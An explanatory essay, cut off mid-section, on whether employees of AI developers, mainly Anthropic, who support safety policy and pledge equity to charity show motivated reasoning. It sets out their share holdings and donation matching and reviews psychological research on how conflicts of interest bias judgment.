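# Motivated Reasoning Among AI Company Employees Who Support Safety Policy and Philanthropy

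## Who are these employees, and what do they stand to gain?

Some critics of the AI industry believe that AI company employees who support safety rules and plan large gifts to charity engage in motivated reasoning. In their view, these employees reach conclusions that suit their employers partly because they want to, usually without noticing. The critics also expect them not to donate to the groups that most directly oppose those companies.

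The employers are the AI developers, the few firms that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Most of the argument concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its managers must legally consider certain wider interests as well as profit. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering (IPO) that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. It has about 5,300 staff, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which cites the prospectus Anthropic filed before the sale.

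Many AI safety donors and employees come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. Its followers give to malaria prevention and animal welfare as well as to work on the dangers of advanced AI. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* lists several links between the movement and people at the top of Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee and the husband of its co-founder Daniela Amodei, co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Chief executive Dario Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. But the Amodeis now keep their distance from the movement.

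There is less evidence about lower-ranking employees. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group. But they are a small fraction of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, and it is unclear how many of the 5,300 hold the views at issue.

The movement's largest grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Since 2014 it has directed more than $8 billion to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and effective altruism itself, according to the Associated Press. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025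 so they would not profit from it personally. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder.

"Safety-oriented" policy means, for most purposes here, the kind of rules that Anthropic listed when it announced a gift to Public First Action, a political group. The list has four parts:

- transparency requirements for the companies that build the most capable models;
- a federal framework for governing AI, with no override of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards;
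- export controls on AI chips;
- targeted regulation of the nearest serious risks, namely AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Safety policy here does not include a halt to the development of more capable models. People who campaign for a halt also see themselves as working for safety, so people who use that label disagree about whether development should continue. Safety-oriented philanthropy means grants to nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, study how to keep AI systems under control, or work on the relevant law. A donor with these concerns may still give mostly to charities that provide bed nets.

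### Pay in shares

AI developers pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares in the company or options to buy shares at a fixed price. Equity normally vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages over several years. Someone who leaves early keeps what has vested and gives up the rest. Employees therefore have a financial interest in the company's success through both the equity they already own and the equity they will receive only if they remain employed there.

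The sums at Anthropic grew very quickly. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* gives the share price investors paid at each recent funding round, adjusted for a ten-for-one share split in September 2026. The last two rows below come from the IPO.

| Date | Event | Value of the company | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private funding round | $61.5 billion | $5.61 |
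| September 2025 | Private funding round | $183 billion | $14.10 |
| February 2026 | Private funding round | $380 billion | $25.91 |
| May 2026 | Private funding round | $965 billion | $58.90 |
| 18 November 2026 | Flotation price | about $1.5 trillion | $83.00 |
| 19 November 2026 | Close of first trading day | about $1.75 trillion | $97.17 |

Shares worth $100,000 at the March 2025 price were worth nearly $1.5 million, before tax, at the flotation price twenty months later. (The $1.5 trillion includes stock options and restricted stock; without such securities the figure is about $1.1 trillion, as the news report *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) explains.)

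The gains are very uneven. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites an estimate by the research firm Sacra that around 2,800 employees could hold at least $1 million each in vested equity, and an estimate by the share marketplace Hill that 598 could hold at least $100 million. Reuters put each of the seven co-founders at close to $20 billion. These are all outside estimates, but the unevenness is plausible because most of the staff joined recently. When The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported on a share buyback in spring 2025, the company had just over 800 employees, so roughly four in five of today's staff joined later, at much higher share prices.

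That buyback was one of the few ways to turn a private company's shares into cash. Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the holdings of current and former staff with at least two years' service, capped at $2 million per person. In 2026 it held a larger sale, a tender offer that let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares to outside investors. Protos dates the sale to April and names Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky among the sellers. Transformer relayed reports that buyers struggled to find employees willing to sell. Those who kept their shares did well, since the April price was less than a third of the flotation price.

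Anthropic's staff can sell their shares only in stages under a lock-up, an agreement that restricts insiders from selling for a set period after a company goes public, so that heavy selling does not push the price down. According to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results. After that, most must use a preset trading plan, in which they commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date. US rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees.

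The largest single release of insider shares, up to 3 billion, comes just after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or on the 180th day after the prospectus, whichever is earlier, according to the filing details in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. That means mid-May 2027 at the latest. WFTV reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their holdings until the spring. The co-founders, however, sold more than 23 million shares in the IPO, worth nearly $2 billion, or between 1% and 2% of what they own.

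So for some months yet, a typical long-serving employee has most of their wealth in one stock and cannot sell it quickly. If that employee finds a safety problem serious enough to delay a product, the resulting fall in the share price reduces their own savings. This is a conflict of interest because personal gain could bias a judgment they owe to others. The conflict exists even if their judgment is not biased.

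### From shares to charity

Giving shares away removes part of that private gain, and Anthropic encourages it. Employees usually give through a donor-advised fund, which is a charitable account. The gift is irrevocable and the donor takes the tax deduction when making it, but can wait years to recommend which charities receive the money. Anthropic works with providers of these accounts, including Daffy.

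The company also promises to match employees' donations of equity to charity with its own shares. According to one employee in a public online discussion, the company adds three shares for each one that relatively early staff give, on up to half of their equity, and one share for each one that later staff give, on up to a quarter. The prospectus supports part of this account. Protos quotes its one-for-one rule, which applies to people whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024.

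The difference between the two sets of terms is large. If an early employee with 1,000 vested shares gives the maximum of 500, the company adds 1,500, so charity gets 2,000 shares and the employee keeps 500. A later employee with the same holding can have 250 shares matched. If they give that many, the company adds 250, so charity gets 500 and the employee keeps 750. If the matched shares follow the donor's choice of charity, as in most matching schemes, the early employee gives up half their shares but decides where twice their original holding goes. The value of the donated shares depends on Anthropic's share price until somebody sells them, so employees who pledge equity reduce their personal stake in the company's success but still have a stake in it as philanthropists.

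Pledging equity to charity also gives employees some power inside the company. thezvi notes that Anthropic employees hold a special class of share that carries votes on certain matters but no claim on profits, and that the company allots these votes almost entirely in proportion to the equity each employee has pledged.

About half of the employees take part in the match, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays the best available figures, which come from TechCrunch. At a share price of about $95, TechCrunch estimated that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match could add about $53 billion. These estimates imply an average match of 2.3 company shares for each donated share. That would be consistent with about two-thirds of the pledged shares coming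 from staff on the older, more generous terms, so a fairly small group of early employees probably accounts for most of this money.

Separately, Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which WFTV values at $112 billion at the flotation price. In October 2026, the company also announced a fund, described in its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), that will hold 5% of its shares, which TechCrunch estimates are worth about $80 billion. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political giving, and has mentioned helping workers displaced by AI as one possible use.

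TechCrunch's total of about $156 billion covers the fund, the staff pledges and the match, but not the founders. Including them, roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares should go to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. That would be about $300 billion at the flotation valuation. The staff pledges and their match alone, at $76 billion, are more than nine times what Coefficient Giving has directed in twelve years. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the leading US developers' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, a figure the Associated Press calls "napkin math".

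All of these totals depend on the share price. In early 2026, when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion, a third of the present figure. The pledge's value could fall as quickly as it rose.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's staff have had more opportunity to cash out than Anthropic's. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX*, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic's buybacks and staff sales totaled billions of dollars while it was private, but were smaller than comparable arrangements at OpenAI. A single OpenAI sale in 2025 totaled $6.6 billion. OpenAI may list its shares as early as 2027. Until it publishes a prospectus, outsiders have no filing that would let them check whether its staff may give equity to charity, or on what terms. The lack of a filing does not show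 that OpenAI's employees are less generous than Anthropic's.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which is publicly traded, so its stock is easy to sell. The stock's price also depends on advertising and cloud computing as well as on AI models. A rule that slowed the most advanced models would therefore probably cost a DeepMind researcher less than an Anthropic employee with the same amount in shares. The charge of financial bias is strongest against employees whose equity is in a company that does little besides build AI, which is why most of the remaining evidence comes from Anthropic.

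### Which promises bind

The most certain part of the expected giving has already happened. Employees donated shares in August 2026, and Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match them, which it settled in October with about 28 million non-voting shares. If the company matched each donated share with either one or three of its own, the employees' donations were worth between about $0.7 billion and $2 billion. Nobody can take that money back, but any of it held in donor-advised funds may not reach a working charity for a long time.

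Pledges that employees have made under the match but not yet carried out are harder to classify. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. One employee has described his pledge of half his equity as legally binding. His description does not establish the terms for everyone, however, and TechCrunch cautions that the final amount depends on whether employees fulfil their commitments.

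Anthropic will decide where the public benefit fund's money goes, so the fund should not count as evidence of what individual employees believe or will give. The 5% requires stockholder approval, and the board will decide on the later additions. Anthropic chose to structure the fund as a limited liability company that it owns outright instead of a 501(c)(3), the standard form of tax-exempt charity in the United States, and has not yet explained how it will govern the fund.

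As far as the public record shows, the founders have only stated an intention to give away 80% of their wealth, and the Giving What We Can pledge has no legal force either. The record of past technology fortunes gives some reason to doubt such promises. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, thinks few technology executives have actually given away their fortunes, and David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend to give modestly or not at all in the early years. Callahan still thinks Anthropic's people will follow through eventually. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a scathing critic of effective altruism, also expects them mostly to keep their word.

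## What is motivated reasoning, and how can it be told from honest disagreement?

An employee with a conflict of interest has a stake in what they conclude. Accusing them of motivated reasoning means also claiming that this stake changed what they believe, by biasing how they searched for evidence or weighed it.

Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), where most later researchers start, distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. People with an accuracy goal want the correct answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. An engineer judging whether a model is safe to release can have both goals if she wants to get the answer right but also hopes it is yes. Researchers usually use the term "motivated reasoning" only for cases where the directional goal dominates.

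Kunda also argued that people cannot believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they adopt the belief they want only if they can build one. They don't realize that their goal influenced which memories and rules they consulted, and that with a different goal they might have justified the opposite. Kunda describes experiments in which psychologists persuaded some students that extraversion leads to success and others that introversion does. Extraverts in the second group rated themselves as less extraverted than those in the first, but still as extraverts.

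Motivated reasoning is easiest when the evidence is plentiful and mixed. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the field, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) report that it seems especially common when information is ambiguous. An employee of an AI developer would struggle to believe that a model never gives dangerous answers while looking at logs of such answers. The employee could much more easily talk themselves into believing that it is better for their company to stay at the frontier, meaning among the few firms with the most capable models, because nobody can look up whether that is true.

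### How a wish bends a belief

Suppose an employee hopes that a claim about the AI frontier is true. Her hope can bias how she looks for evidence, how she judges it, and when she decides she has looked enough.

The search begins in memory. In one experiment Kunda reviews, people who had come to see introversion as desirable recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and recalled them sooner. Similarly, the employee may think of the release her company delayed before she thinks of the one it hurried. Selective memory is probably not the largest part of the problem, since Hutmacher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that found only a small overall effect on memory. People sometimes remember unwelcome facts very well because they want to rebut them. People also choose sources that agree with them when they look for new information. Experts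 do this too, and one team found the habit in clinical psychologists making diagnoses.

The evidence is clearest for unequal scrutiny. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one concluding that it deterred crime and one concluding that it did not. Each side found more fault with the methods of the study it disliked, raising legitimate concerns such as small samples and missing controls. Kunda and a colleague later gave people a study linking caffeine to the course of a serious disease. Those with a reason to dislike the conclusion listed fewer strengths in the method, although they still rated its strong parts above its weak ones. An employee can do the same with a critical report on her company. Her objections may all be valid, but she is biased if she doesn't raise the same ones about a report she likes.

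The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues proposed that people with different goals reason in much the same way but stop, or "freeze", at different points. The employee might stop thinking after an hour if her reasoning so far favors staying at the frontier, but continue if it favors leaving. Kunda accepted that this happens but argued that goals also change which considerations come to mind. Hutmacher and colleagues think both could be true, and say that researchers still cannot tell which process is at work in a given case.

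Trying harder to be accurate may not reduce motivated reasoning much. Kunda suspected that a strong wish to be right could even increase the bias of someone who also wants a particular answer, because the extra effort produces better justifications. Nobody had seriously tested this in 1990, and later findings conflict. Some researchers find less bias among people with stronger scientific reasoning, while others find that able people use their ability to defend what they already think. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan notes that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion. AI researchers' technical skill is therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that their reasoning is motivated.

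Money is also only one possible motive. Hutmacher and colleagues include material incentives but give more weight to a person's identity, and they discuss a proposal that other goals bias people only to the extent that they involve identity. For someone who joined an AI developer to make AI safe, concluding that the company makes the world more dangerous would mean seeing several years of their own work as harmful, on top of any financial loss. If identity matters this much, an employee who gives away all their shares still has a strong reason to want the company to be right.

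### One sentence, six explanations

When an employee says it is better for her company to stay at the frontier, motivated reasoning is one of at least six possible explanations.

She may be lying to protect her job when she actually thinks the company makes things worse. Or she may believe what she says but censor herself by leaving out a critical view, such as that it would be even better if every company stopped. There may also be a selection effect, where she held the view before she applied, while people who disagreed never applied or soon left. Or she may have learned it from colleagues, who know things about the models that outsiders don't and whose judgment she has come to trust.

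Finally, she may have a sound argument. If several firms are going to build very capable models anyway, a careful firm among them can study the dangers firsthand and show lawmakers which safeguards are practical. Whether this works depends on facts such as how much the careful firm's presence speeds up the others.

The six explanations form fifteen pairs. Comparing what she says in private with what she says in public distinguishes between the two explanations in eight of those pairs, which share the second row below.

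| Explanations to separate | What to look at | What each predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Lying and self-censorship | What she privately thinks of the sentence | A liar rejects it. A self-censor accepts it and adds the criticism she omits in public. |
| Either of those and any of the other four | Whether an anonymous survey or private messages match her public statements | Lying and self-censorship produce a gap. The other four do not. |
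| Motivated reasoning and selection | What she said before she had any prospect of the job | Under selection she already held the view. Under motivated reasoning it came with the stake. |
| Selection and learning from colleagues | What she said between accepting the job and starting work | Under selection she already held the view. Under learning she acquired it at work. |
| Motivated reasoning and learning from colleagues | Contractors who work beside staff but own no equity, and equity holders who rarely meet colleagues | Under motivated reasoning the belief goes with the equity. Under learning it goes with the contact. |
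| Motivated reasoning and sound argument | Her verdict on the same argument when a rival with an equal safety record makes it | A motivated reasoner finds a flaw. Someone who follows the argument accepts it. |
| Selection and sound argument | Well-informed people who study the question and never wanted the job | If the argument is sound, most of them come to accept it. If only selection is at work, they stay divided. |
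| Learning from colleagues and sound argument | The reasons she gives when an outsider presses her | Someone who learned the view on trust cites her colleagues. Someone with an argument gives steps that the outsider can check. |

These tests are hard to apply, and some can mislead. A person who argued publicly about AI before taking the job leaves a dated record of her views, but if she was hoping to work there when she wrote, she already had a directional goal. People can also pick up a biased belief from colleagues without sharing the motive behind it. If fifty people with large stakes have talked themselves into a belief, a newcomer with no shares who sensibly trusts them will end up believing it too.

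More than one of these explanations can apply at once. A company may attract people who already partly agree with it, and they may then become more confident than the evidence warrants. Motivated reasoning is particularly hard to distinguish from sound argument because a clever person who wants to reach a conclusion will find a good argument for it if one exists, and will then be both biased and right.

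### How different starting beliefs can look like bias

People with nothing at stake can also show the pattern that looks most like motivated reasoning, simply because their beliefs differed before they saw the new evidence.

Suppose an optimist thinks it 80% likely that a careful company at the frontier makes AI safer, and a skeptic thinks it 20% likely. Neither has a stake in the answer. A new study concludes that such a company makes AI safer. Before reading its conclusion, both think the study is 50% likely to be sound. Assume a sound study always gets the right answer and a flawed one is equally likely to give either answer.

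The optimist expected a sound study to reach this conclusion 80% of the time and a flawed one 50% of the time. After seeing the result, the optimist should think the study 62% likely to be sound. The skeptic expected a sound study to reach this conclusion only 20% of the time, and should think the study 29% likely to be sound. Both are reasoning correctly, though to an onlooker they seem to be judging the same methods by whether they like the result. Both also become more confident in the study's conclusion, the optimist going from 80% to 92% and the skeptic from 20% to 43%.

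Psychologists have argued for half a century about how to tell motivated reasoning from the effect of prior beliefs. Kunda conceded that prior beliefs could explain the results of many of the experiments she reviewed. Smokers, for example, found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less persuasive than nonsmokers did, but they may have thought smoking less dangerous before they read it. Hutmacher and colleagues call this an "observational equivalence problem" because people mostly already believe what they want to be true, so either the desire or the belief could produce the same judgment.

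Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticize the two standard experiments on political bias. In one, researchers describe the same methods to everybody but tell some people that the study reached a politically welcome conclusion and others that it reached an unwelcome one. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile source. Tappin and colleagues argue that switching the conclusion or the source often changes other things that affect reasoning along with the political motive. Readers may also find an unwelcome conclusion less plausible given what they already know, and they may have found a hostile source unreliable in the past.

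Druckman and McGrath (2019) similarly argue in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* that Americans may be divided over climate change because they disagree about which evidence is credible, even if they all want accurate beliefs. They think the findings fit this explanation as well as the usual one, that conservatives reject evidence they dislike. Disputes about AI could easily work the same way. If an employee trusts her company's internal tests and a campaigner trusts former staff who left in protest, they can read the same news and move further apart without either engaging in motivated reasoning.

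Researchers can separate the effects of wishes from those of prior beliefs by controlling who has which wish. In an experiment that Kunda ran with a colleague, participants watched a man get a perfect score in a sample of a history quiz. Some expected to play with him in the coming game, and others expected to play against him. Those who expected to be his partner rated him as better at history and attributed less of his score to luck than those who expected to be his opponent. The experimenters had assigned the roles at random, so prior beliefs cannot explain the difference.

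In another of her studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of it were less convinced than women who drank little. Men, who presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine but were not at risk, showed no such difference. More recently, Celniker and Ditto (2024) asked people what they believed about a policy and what they wanted, then had them judge a made-up study of it, hiding the results from some. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, people's beliefs and wishes both biased their judgments.

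Motivated reasoning is real, and Hutmacher and colleagues note that researchers have replicated the basic effect many times. But that does not show that any particular employee is doing it. Before they accepted equity, AI company employees already differed from the companies' critics in what they had read and whom they trusted. If a survey found that employees view AI companies more favorably than outsiders do, motivated reasoning and different prior beliefs would explain the result equally well.

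Philosophers and psychologists also disagree about whether unequal scrutiny is a mistake. Some hold that a person with good reasons for a view should expect arguments against it to contain flaws, and is right to look harder for them. Others reply that this is true only if the person gathered those reasons fairly, which people often don't, since they choose whom to listen to. Both camps in AI forget this reply too easily, though a person's friends, employer and reading often come from the same small circle.

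### People who know that they are biased

Kunda's account implies that people would drop a bias if they noticed it, because they want to think of themselves as objective. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) reports an exception. Many people who have a moral reason for favoring a belief know that they are biased toward it and approve of the bias.

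Their first two studies had 122 and 225 American participants, recruited online. Participants said whether they believed each of several claims, such as that God exists, that people have free will or that genetically modified food is safe. They also rated their evidence, the moral benefits of believing (such as being more helpful to society) and the practical benefits (such as an easier life or being better liked). One question about evidence, which was close to Kunda's own test, asked participants to imagine telling a perfectly open-minded and rational listener everything they knew, and to estimate how probable that listener would then find the claim.

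People believed 90% of the claims they thought their evidence favored and 17% of those they thought it did not. But among the fifth of claims with the highest moral value to the person, they believed 43% of those they thought the evidence did not favor. They also felt fairly justified in doing so, averaging 4.9 on a seven-point scale. Practical benefits had no such effect once the researchers took moral benefits into account.

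These were self-reports, which can be wrong, so Cusimano and Lombrozo tried to produce the bias in another study, with 1,070 participants. They used two real studies of restaurant tipping from the 1990s with very similar methods. One found that white customers left larger tips than nonwhite customers, and the other found no difference. Each participant read about the methods of one study. Half also learned its results, and the rest learned only its research questions.

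Participants who learned that the study had found a racial difference rated its quality at 3.49 out of 7, compared with 3.84 among those who saw the same methods without the results. When the study had found no difference, learning the results barely changed the rating (3.65 with the results, 3.63 without). Prior beliefs do not explain this, because the unwelcome result was, if anything, the one people expected. In a pilot survey of 200 people, respondents guessed on average that Black customers tipped less.

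The researchers then asked participants how much their view that such beliefs are disrespectful had influenced their assessment. Those who had read the unwelcome result reported more influence (4.24 out of 7) than those who had seen only that study's methods and questions (3.59). Across all the groups, 74% said the influence had been the right amount, and people who reported more influence were just as content with it. In a later study with 700 participants, Cusimano and Lombrozo looked for the usual tendency to see more bias in others than in oneself, but did not find it for this moral bias.

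The bias Cusimano and Lombrozo produced was small, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and opinions about tipping are very different from decisions about AI. The distinction between moral and practical benefits still matters for AI company employees, because believing that their company should stay at the frontier offers both. The belief protects the value of their shares and supports a mission that many of them regard as a duty. An employee who would be ashamed to believe something for the sake of the share price might be comfortable believing it out of loyalty to the mission, and the belief would still protect the shares. Cusimano and Lombrozo did not test mixed motives of this kind, but they found in one study that people tended to see moral and practical benefits in the same beliefs, with a correlation of 0.53. Also, an employee who admits to being biased has not necessarily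 corrected for it.

### What a motive does to a claim

Even if someone could prove that an employee believes in staying at the frontier only because she wants to, the belief could still be true. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. A drug company's statistician may badly want a trial to succeed, and the drug may still work. If the employee gives an argument that others can check, they should check it, and her shares in the company don't affect whether its premises are true.

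Outsiders often cannot check a claim, though. If an employee says that a new model is safe to release, based on tests that only the company has seen, listeners have to rely on her word. How much they should trust it depends on how often she would say the same thing if the model were unsafe, and a motive can change that.

In an example with invented numbers, 100 planned releases are safe and 100 are unsafe. An unbiased insider calls 90 of the safe releases safe, and mistakenly calls 20 of the unsafe ones safe. A biased insider calls 95 of the safe releases and 60 of the unsafe ones safe.

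| Insider | Safe releases called "safe" | Unsafe releases called "safe" | Chance of safety after "safe" | Chance of safety after "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 82% | 11% |
| Biased | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 61% | 11% |

The unbiased insider says "safe" 110 times and is right 90 times (82%), while the biased one says it 155 times and is right 95 times (61%). The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, expresses the same difference. The unbiased insider is 4.5 times more likely to say "safe" if the release is safe than if it is unsafe. The biased insider is only about 1.6 times more likely to say it, so her reassurance is weak evidence that the release is safe.

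Her warnings are as informative as an unbiased insider's. The unbiased insider says "unsafe" 90 times, and 10 of those releases are actually safe. The biased insider says it 45 times, and 5 are safe. Either way, the chance that the release is safe falls to 11%. The exact match comes from the numbers chosen here, but in general people rarely speak against their own interest without good reason. The bias does harm by making her miss more unsafe releases. She warns about roughly 40 of the 100, compared with about 80 for the unbiased insider.

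A listener usually does not know whether an insider is biased. If biased and unbiased insiders are equally likely, hearing one say "safe" raises the chance of safety to about 70%. More opinions help only if they are independent. Four biased insiders who each concluded "safe" separately would raise the chance to 86%, more than one unbiased insider would. But colleagues see the same test results, own the same shares and talk to each other. If three of them are in effect repeating the fourth, the chance stays close to 61%, the figure for a single biased insider.

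Critics of AI companies have motives too. Someone who has spent years campaigning for a halt to AI development has a reputation, friendships and perhaps a salary that depend on the danger being real. If such a critic says "unsafe" about 95 of the 100 unsafe releases and 60 of the 100 safe ones, their warning raises the chance of danger from 50% to only 61%, just as the biased insider's reassurance raises the chance of safety to only 61%. By the same reasoning, a longtime critic who concedes that a particular release is safe deserves to be taken as seriously as an employee who says that one is unsafe. Kahan warns against seeing motivated reasoning only in people who disagree with us, and the accusation is tempting to believe because it lets the accuser avoid answering the argument.

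## How strongly do pay and employment bend judgment in other fields?

The larger this kind of bias usually is, the more outsiders should discount an AI company employee's reassurance. Psychologists and economists have measured it in people whose job or pay gave them a reason to favor one side, including law students, auditors, drug researchers and Wall Street managers. Some of these studies also test whether biased people believe what they say.

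### Experiments that assign people a side

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues used a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. They gave 94 pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony and made one student in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each student privately predicted what the judge had awarded, earning a small bonus if the prediction was close, and then the pair tried to negotiate a settlement.

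Half the pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony. In those pairs, plaintiffs predicted an award about $18,500 higher than defendants did, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. The other half learned their roles only after reading. Their predictions differed by about $7,000, and 6% failed to settle. Both groups had the same stakes when they made their predictions, so the difference must come from how they had read the case. Much of the bias seems to form while people take in the evidence, and it is hard to remove afterwards.

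These were students arguing over one lawsuit for small sums, but the bias also appears in larger samples and outside the laboratory. Stark and Milyavsky randomly assigned 468 students from twelve US law schools to represent one side of an injury case. They note that earlier research found both lawyers and law students overconfident and self-serving on average when they represent a client. Babcock and two other colleagues linked the same bias to breakdowns in contract talks for public school teachers.

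Auditors have a legal duty to judge a company's accounts impartially, even though the company pays them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms five short cases in which the accounting rules did not settle the answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. More experienced auditors were no less biased.

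In the earlier example with invented numbers, an unbiased insider wrongly called 20 of 100 unsafe releases safe. If working for the company shifted her judgment by the same eight percentage points as the auditors', she would call 28 of them safe. Assuming she judged the safe releases as before, she would then be right 76% of the time when she called a release safe, down from 82%. That drop is much smaller than in the example, where the biased insider was right only 61% of the time.

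Eight points could easily be too low for real life, because nobody in the experiment had a real client or a fee to lose. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. Their consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title, and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. But the result is not very secure. When the auditors valued the disputed items themselves, those working for the company gave more favorable figures, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

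### Do biased people believe what they say?

Moore and his co-authors ran a second experiment to test whether such people are only exaggerating for a client. They put 112 people, mostly in their twenties, in groups of four to negotiate the sale of a fictional company. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients openly, then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of $14 million, the figure a panel of finance and accounting professors had settled on.

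At this point, sellers' agents still privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, which suggests that they had not merely been exaggerating. The agents knew that their role had affected them, rating its influence at 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, but they had little idea how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

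Some agents received a flat fee, some earned more if the price suited their client, and some depended on the client to reward them with future business. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference in bias between these groups, and concluded that answering to a client mattered more than money. However, with only 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and pay, the experiment could have missed anything but a large effect. The sums were also tiny, since moving the sale price by $4 million changed an agent's pay by $2.

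The evidence is stronger that bias persists without a financial stake. In a third experiment, where every agent earned a fixed $9, sellers' agents still valued the company at $16.5 million and buyers' agents at $11.3 million. More than half the agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only a quarter were.

The agents' private valuations may also reflect a desire to stay consistent with the position they had already taken in public. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility but think working professionals would feel the same pressure more strongly. An employee who has spent years defending her company in public probably feels that stronger pressure. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) coined "moral seduction" in an earlier paper about auditing scandals, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, to describe how professionals become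 compromised without noticing.

### Company money and drug trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) pooled papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funders. This is the latest version of a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. The searches for the journal version run to mid-2015.

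Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable conclusion overall. If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored ones would. Sloppy methods do not seem to explain the difference, because the standard checks for a badly run trial could not account for it.

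Most of the likely causes do not involve self-deception. A company may mainly fund trials of drugs that it has good reason to expect will work, compare its drug with a weak alternative, or leave an unwelcome result unpublished. One finding is closer to motivated reasoning, though it rests on only six papers. The conclusions of company-sponsored studies matched the studies' own results only 0.83 times as often as in other research. Presumably some researchers described disappointing results favorably. But a sponsor's edits could produce the same mismatch, so the review provides a lot of evidence about how funding can tilt a published literature and little about what individual scientists believe.

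### Wall Street managers and their own homes

Before the 2008 financial crisis, US banks pooled home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments, a business called securitization. House prices across 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Many people later concluded that the bankers knew a crash was coming and sold the securities anyway. Lawsuits uncovered emails in which some bankers called the securities garbage.

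In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested this theory by looking at what the bankers did with their own homes. A manager who secretly expected a crash might keep selling mortgage securities for her bonus, but she would have no such reason to buy herself a second house at the top of the market.

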